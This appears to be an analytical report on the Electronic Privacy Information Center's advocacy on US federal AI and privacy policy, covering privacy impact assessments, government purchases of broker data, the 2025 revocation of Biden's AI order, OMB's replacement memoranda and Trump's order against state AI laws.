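EPIC's worst example was an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) programme that monitored immigrants outside detention with GPS ankle monitors and phone apps that used facial recognition. ICE ran it for nearly 20 years without a separate PIA, maintaining that an existing PIA for another records system covered it. When ICE finally published an assessment in 2023, it referred to its contractor only as the "ATD Servicer", although EPIC knew the company to be BI. The omission matters because vendors differ in how accurate their software is and how well they protect data.

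EPIC had tried to enforce the law in court. In 2017 it sued a presidential commission that was collecting voters' data without a PIA, and it says it eventually got the data deleted. In 2018 it sued over a proposed citizenship question on the census. The government later dropped the question, but only after losing a different case in the Supreme Court. EPIC admitted that courts had generally ruled against it on standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff must usually show that it was itself injured, which is difficult when the complaint is that an agency did not write a document. EPIC concluded that lawsuits by outside groups were not a reliable way to make agencies comply.

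EPIC therefore asked OMB to bar agencies from switching on a system before finishing its PIA. It also asked for a searchable public database of PIAs and the names of vendors. In EPIC's *Coalition Comment to OMB on Privacy Impact Assessments* (2024), 26 other groups joined it in similar requests. They ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union to the National Taxpayers Union, so support extended beyond privacy specialists.

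EPIC's memo had asked for a PIA when an agency buys AI that handles personal data, but its comment asked for one whenever an agency buys or uses AI. EPIC reasoned that buying a system trained on personal data amounts to collecting those data. This argument is too broad, because a trained model does not ordinarily store its training records in a form that an agency can look up. EPIC did point to research in which ChatGPT revealed real people's personal information, so some models can expose personal data. The risk is much lower for software that identifies crops in satellite photographs, and a PIA for every such tool would add paperwork without protecting anyone.

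### Buying data without a warrant

Commercially available information (CAI) raises a different problem, because an agency can sometimes buy what it would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for information that people can reasonably expect to stay private. For decades, courts held that people gave up that expectation when they shared information with a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed this rule, deciding that the government had needed a warrant to get a week of a suspect's location records from his phone company. The Court reasoned that such records reveal intimate details of a person's life and that few people can live without a phone.

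But if a phone app records its users' movements and sells the records to a data broker, an agency can buy them from the broker. Agencies have read *Carpenter* as applying only when the government compels a company to hand over records, so they do not seek a warrant when a company is willing to sell. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 has a similar gap. It stops phone and internet companies from giving certain customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not stop them from selling the records to a broker, or the broker from selling them to the government.

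This account comes from the *Joint Comment Regarding OMB's Request for Information on Executive Branch Agency Handling*, which EPIC, the Brennan Center and 14 other groups sent to OMB on 16 December 2024. Its examples suggest that the practice is common. The military bought location data from Muslim prayer apps, and the Internal Revenue Service used a commercial database to try to track suspects. The Secret Service argued that phone users had consented by accepting their apps' terms of service. Three parts of the Department of Homeland Security bought location data without an approved PIA, and an employee at one of them used such data to follow coworkers.

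The groups wrote that these purchases violate the spirit of *Carpenter*, "if not its letter". That is fair, since the Court did not say how its reasoning applied to other kinds of data. Defenders of the practice can reply that a marketing firm may buy the same records without asking a judge, and OMB noted that responsible use of commercially available information supports many agencies' work. The groups' best answer is that the government, unlike a marketing firm, can arrest, deport or imprison people.

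The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have closed the gap, but it stalled in the Senate after passing the House in 2024. The groups asked OMB itself to impose the same rule on agencies. Police and intelligence agencies would need a warrant, court order or subpoena to buy data if they would need one to demand it. Other agencies could not buy such data and pass it on. The groups also wanted similar limits on searches of data agencies already held, and recommended budget cuts for agencies that broke the rule.

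The Federal Register's *Request for Information* (2024), which contained OMB's questions to the public, excluded data used for national security, following the wording of Biden's order. OMB could therefore have acted on purchases by ordinary law enforcement, but much of what the groups wanted for intelligence agencies was outside the scope of its questions.

In its summary of the comment, EPIC (2024) said that data brokers were free to gather and sell financial, location and medical data because the United States had no comprehensive privacy law. A rule for agencies would stop the government from buying these records, but a data minimization law could keep many of them from being sold to anyone.

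### What came of the comments

OMB issued no new rules on PIAs or CAI before Trump revoked the order. In November 2024 its officials told GAO that they had reviewed the comments on PIAs but had no plan yet for new guidance. OMB had given GAO no further update by January 2026, and its latest guidance on conducting PIAs dates from 2016. The deadline for comments on CAI came only five weeks before the revocation. The Federal Privacy Council's *OMB Guidance*, which lists OMB's privacy documents up to November 2025, includes no later memorandum devoted to PIAs or CAI. The closest thing is OMB's April 2025 rules on buying AI, which require agencies to involve their privacy officials early when the AI handles personal data.

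Other agencies finished more of the work that the order's privacy section called for. The National Science Foundation funded a research network on privacy-preserving technology in February 2024. NIST published its guidelines on differential privacy in March 2025, two months after Trump revoked the order.

In March 2026, GAO recommended that OMB issue guidance, or help agencies share information, on how to account for AI in PIAs. EPIC had asked for such guidance in its August 2023 memo. Jeramie Scott, the EPIC lawyer who handled its comments on PIAs, was one of the twelve experts on GAO's panel. OMB did not comment on GAO's draft.

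## How did EPIC respond when the order was revoked?

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. EPIC condemned the change eleven days later, and in March it joined other groups in asking OMB to keep its main rules for government AI. OMB kept much of the rules' structure but dropped several protections for individuals. By December EPIC was defending state AI laws against another executive order.

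### The two orders of January 2025

In *Executive Order 14148* (2025), Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, on subjects from drug prices to the census. The AI order took up one line in the list, and Trump's opening explanation covered diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, but not AI.

Three days later, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10, its rules for how agencies use AI, and M-24-18, its rules for how they buy it.

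OMB's rules therefore stayed in place until April, even though the order that had prompted them had been revoked. But Trump also told agencies to grant "all available exemptions" from any conflicting rule that they could not change immediately. Under M-24-10, those exemptions would have included waivers.

EPIC's statement wrongly attributes the revocation to the order of 23 January. Trump dated the revocation to 20 January in a letter to Congress printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025). The White House had made the same mistake in its fact sheet.

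### EPIC's statement of 31 January

EPIC (2025) called the change "irresponsible" and typical of the "all-gas, no-brakes approach to AI" that technology leaders close to Trump supported. Most of its short statement answers the claim that safety measures hold back innovation. EPIC wrote that this could be true only if AI developers were "fundamentally non-innovative". It saw no evidence that basic transparency, reporting and acknowledgement of risk had slowed the spread of AI, but saw extensive evidence that AI was already harming people. EPIC argued that removing the safeguards without proposing any others would make those harms worse.

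EPIC's remark about non-innovative developers is more a taunt than an argument, since a badly designed rule can slow an innovative company too. EPIC had a stronger case for calling the requirements basic, since Biden's order made developers disclose their safety tests but didn't require them to pass any.

EPIC was also right that Trump had offered no substitute for those reports. It was less fair about government AI, because Trump had told OMB to revise its rules, and a revision could keep many of the safeguards. Agencies also had to undo only those policies that conflicted with Trump's new policy, whereas EPIC wrote that they had to undo "any policies or procedures" that complied with Biden's order.

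### The case for revocation

The administration's main reason for revoking the order was competition. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), Biden's "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" would stifle private innovation and threaten the country's technological lead. Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, later made a similar complaint about the government's own use of AI, saying in a White House statement (2025) that agencies were falling behind largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

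A good defence of this view starts with the harm that delay can do. If software could get disability payments to claimants sooner, they wait another month for every month an agency spends on assessments, and that harm won't appear in any incident report. The rules can also confuse the people who apply them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science think tank, found that agencies and vendors could struggle with AI guidance added to general purchasing rules, particularly in working out when to assess risks. And a president who believes that leadership in AI will bring lasting military and economic advantages may not want to wait for proof that a rule is slowing companies down, since the country could lose its lead by then.

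This reasoning supports simpler forms and faster purchasing, but it is a weaker case for ending the developers' reports. Few companies had to write them, and the government could have learned about dangerous models from them.

Neither side had measured the order's effect on innovation. The White House said the order hindered innovation but named no product it had delayed and did not estimate the size of the effect. EPIC had at least published reports on the harms of generative AI, but on innovation it pointed to the rapid spread of AI, which might have been faster without the order. Friedler and Selbst (2025) report in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that agencies listed more than 2,000 uses of AI in their 2024 inventories. But the minimum practices became compulsory only that December, so the total is weak evidence of whether they slowed agencies down.

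### The letter of March 2025

On 6 March EPIC and 12 other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Urban League, wrote to Russell Vought, OMB's new director. They asked him to keep M-24-10's AI use case inventories and related duties to inform the public, as well as its minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

The groups chose arguments that might appeal to Vought. In the letter, which the ACLU (2025) released, they stressed American leadership in AI and the waste of taxpayers' money on harmful systems. They also quoted Trump's own order of December 2020, in which he told agencies to protect "privacy, civil rights, civil liberties, and American values" when using AI. In its summary of the letter, EPIC (2025) gave three reasons to keep the rules: Trump's order was a precedent for them, AI was already widespread in government, and federal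 law supported the safeguards.

The groups had a strong legal argument for the inventories, because the Advancing American AI Act requires agencies to keep them. Their argument for the minimum practices was weaker. They cited the AI in Government Act of 2020, which directed OMB to identify best practices for finding and reducing discrimination by AI, but the passage they quoted does not require agencies to follow those practices or to switch off a system that fails them. Vought could arguably have made much of the list of minimum practices advisory and still complied with the 2020 act.

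EPIC was now defending rules it had criticized a year earlier. The letter described M-24-10 as a "functional, effective compromise" and did not include EPIC's proposed bans or limits on data collection. The administration was committed to removing rules, so keeping the existing ones was probably the most EPIC could hope for.

Other groups also wanted to keep parts of the system. FAS and 16 scientific and technical organisations wrote separately that day to support the inventories (*Federation of American Scientists and 16 Tech Organizations Call on OMB*, 2025). A week later BSA (2025), a software industry association, urged OMB to remove barriers to AI but also to base agencies' risk management on one "consensus- and risk-based framework".

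### What OMB kept and what it dropped

OMB issued its replacement memos on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, governs how they buy it.

In a fact sheet reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, the administration said the two memoranda "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction". Friedler and Selbst were more struck by the continuity, although Friedler had contributed to M-24-10 and might have been expected to stress what was lost. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) also emphasized continuity. The table compares the main safeguards.

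| Safeguard in M-24-10 | Treatment in M-25-21 |
|---|---|
| Yearly public inventories | Kept; OMB decides their contents in separate instructions |
| Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | Merged into one class, "high-impact AI" |
| Testing, impact assessments, monitoring and staff training | Kept in shorter form |
| Duty to stop using AI that fails the minimum practices | Kept, with a new deadline of 3 April 2026 |
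| Public summaries of waivers | Kept |
| Human review and appeals | Kept, "when appropriate" |
| Notice to people harmed by an AI-assisted decision | Removed |
| Right to opt out | Removed, except in some pilot programmes |
| Duty to reduce bias and unequal outcomes | Narrowed to effects that may break the law |

The coalition got most of what it asked for, though perhaps not because of its letter. Federal law already required inventories and some guidance on discrimination, and editing M-24-10 was much less work than starting again.

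The loss of individual notice is the most serious change for the public. If fraud-detection software flagged a benefit claim and the agency rejected it, M-24-10 generally required the agency to tell the claimant that AI had contributed to the decision. Under M-25-21, the claimant should still be able to appeal and have a person review the case, but may never learn that software flagged the claim. The agency's inventory may list the software, but not whose claims it flagged. A claimant who does not know about the software is unlikely to ask whether it made a mistake.

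OMB also removed the words "equity" and "bias". M-24-10 had told agencies to reduce disparities that caused harmful bias or decreased equity, even if those disparities were legal. Under M-25-21, agencies look for effects that may violate civil rights and other laws, and take "appropriate" steps against them. In a separate 2025 order, Trump rejected the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because it hurts one group much more than others, even if nobody intended the harm. Friedler and Selbst consider that doctrine much more important for AI than the law on deliberate discrimination. This is plausible, since few developers intend to build a racist system but many train software on records of past discrimination.

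EPIC had wanted OMB to ban emotion recognition. M-24-10 stopped short of a ban but presumed that software for detecting emotions was rights-impacting. OMB left this software off its new list of presumed high-impact uses, along with many uses in education and the protection of voting systems. The software must still meet the minimum practices if it fits the general definition of high-impact AI, but an agency official now has to recognise that it does.

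The definition still covers only AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action, a test EPIC criticized in 2024. M-25-22 uses "the primary basis" instead, which is narrower if agencies take it literally, because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis.

Agencies also gained more freedom to decide which rules apply to them. An "appropriate agency official" can now find that a listed use is not high-impact if the official notifies the chief AI officer in writing. EPIC had wanted someone independent to oversee such decisions. If the chief AI officer approves a pilot programme of "limited scale and duration", it needs to follow the minimum practices only where practicable. OMB set no numerical limit on either scale or duration.

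EPIC's clearest gain from 2024, the public summaries of waivers, survived, though Brookings mistook them for a new requirement.

### The new rules on buying AI

OMB made a sharper break in its purchasing rules. Goodman (2025), a Rutgers law professor, explains in *Accelerating AI in the US Government* that the Biden administration had treated "procurement as policy", using federal purchases to raise standards across the market, as EPIC had hoped. Goodman finds that Vought's OMB had little interest in this and mainly wanted agencies to buy AI faster and more cheaply.

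OMB dropped the specific rules for generative AI, such as requirements to mark possibly deceptive synthetic content and to give agencies information about training data. It also stopped requiring agencies to follow NIST's risk framework. But when agencies buy high-impact AI, contracts must still ensure compliance with the minimum practices, as Friedler and Selbst point out. Goodman therefore overstates the change in saying that the testing requirements for the riskiest systems were gone.

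M-25-22 contains a limited form of the data minimization that EPIC had long wanted. Vendors may collect and keep agency data only when "reasonably necessary" for the contract's purposes. Contracts must also permanently prohibit vendors from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. These terms do not reduce the data that the government itself collects about people.

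No EPIC response to the April memoranda is known. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had made similar demands in 2023, told FedScoop that the core requirements survived "on paper". He doubted that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting group, would follow them. The new purchasing rules were still current in May 2026, according to the OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies.

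### The order against state AI laws

The next major AI order that EPIC criticized was aimed at the states. Trump signed it on 11 December 2025, and EPIC described its main instructions the next day in *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025). The Justice Department was to lead a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify state laws too "onerous" for AI companies and try to deny broadband money to the states that had them. Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain how state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" might be unfair and deceptive.

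EPIC's Alan Butler called Trump's order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now". His colleague John Davisson pointed out that Trump had identified no legal authority for overriding state laws, as EPIC reported in *Trump signs executive order on 'national framework' for AI regulation* (2025). This is a serious objection because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. But Trump could still pressure the states without that power. A lawsuit is expensive to defend even if the state wins, and a legislature counting on broadband money may drop its AI bill.

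Trump also proposed to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard", so that companies wouldn't have to follow different laws in different states. EPIC's Caitriona Fitzgerald replied that Congress could set a strong national minimum and still let states deal with new risks. She said states were regulating AI because they saw the harms and Congress had failed to act. Her argument is strongest on timing, because Trump was attacking state laws before there was a national standard to replace them.

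In the order, Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to develop a "reporting and disclosure standard," the closest thing in it to a substitute for Biden's reporting duty. EPIC noted that he had not yet specified what legal authority the commission would use.
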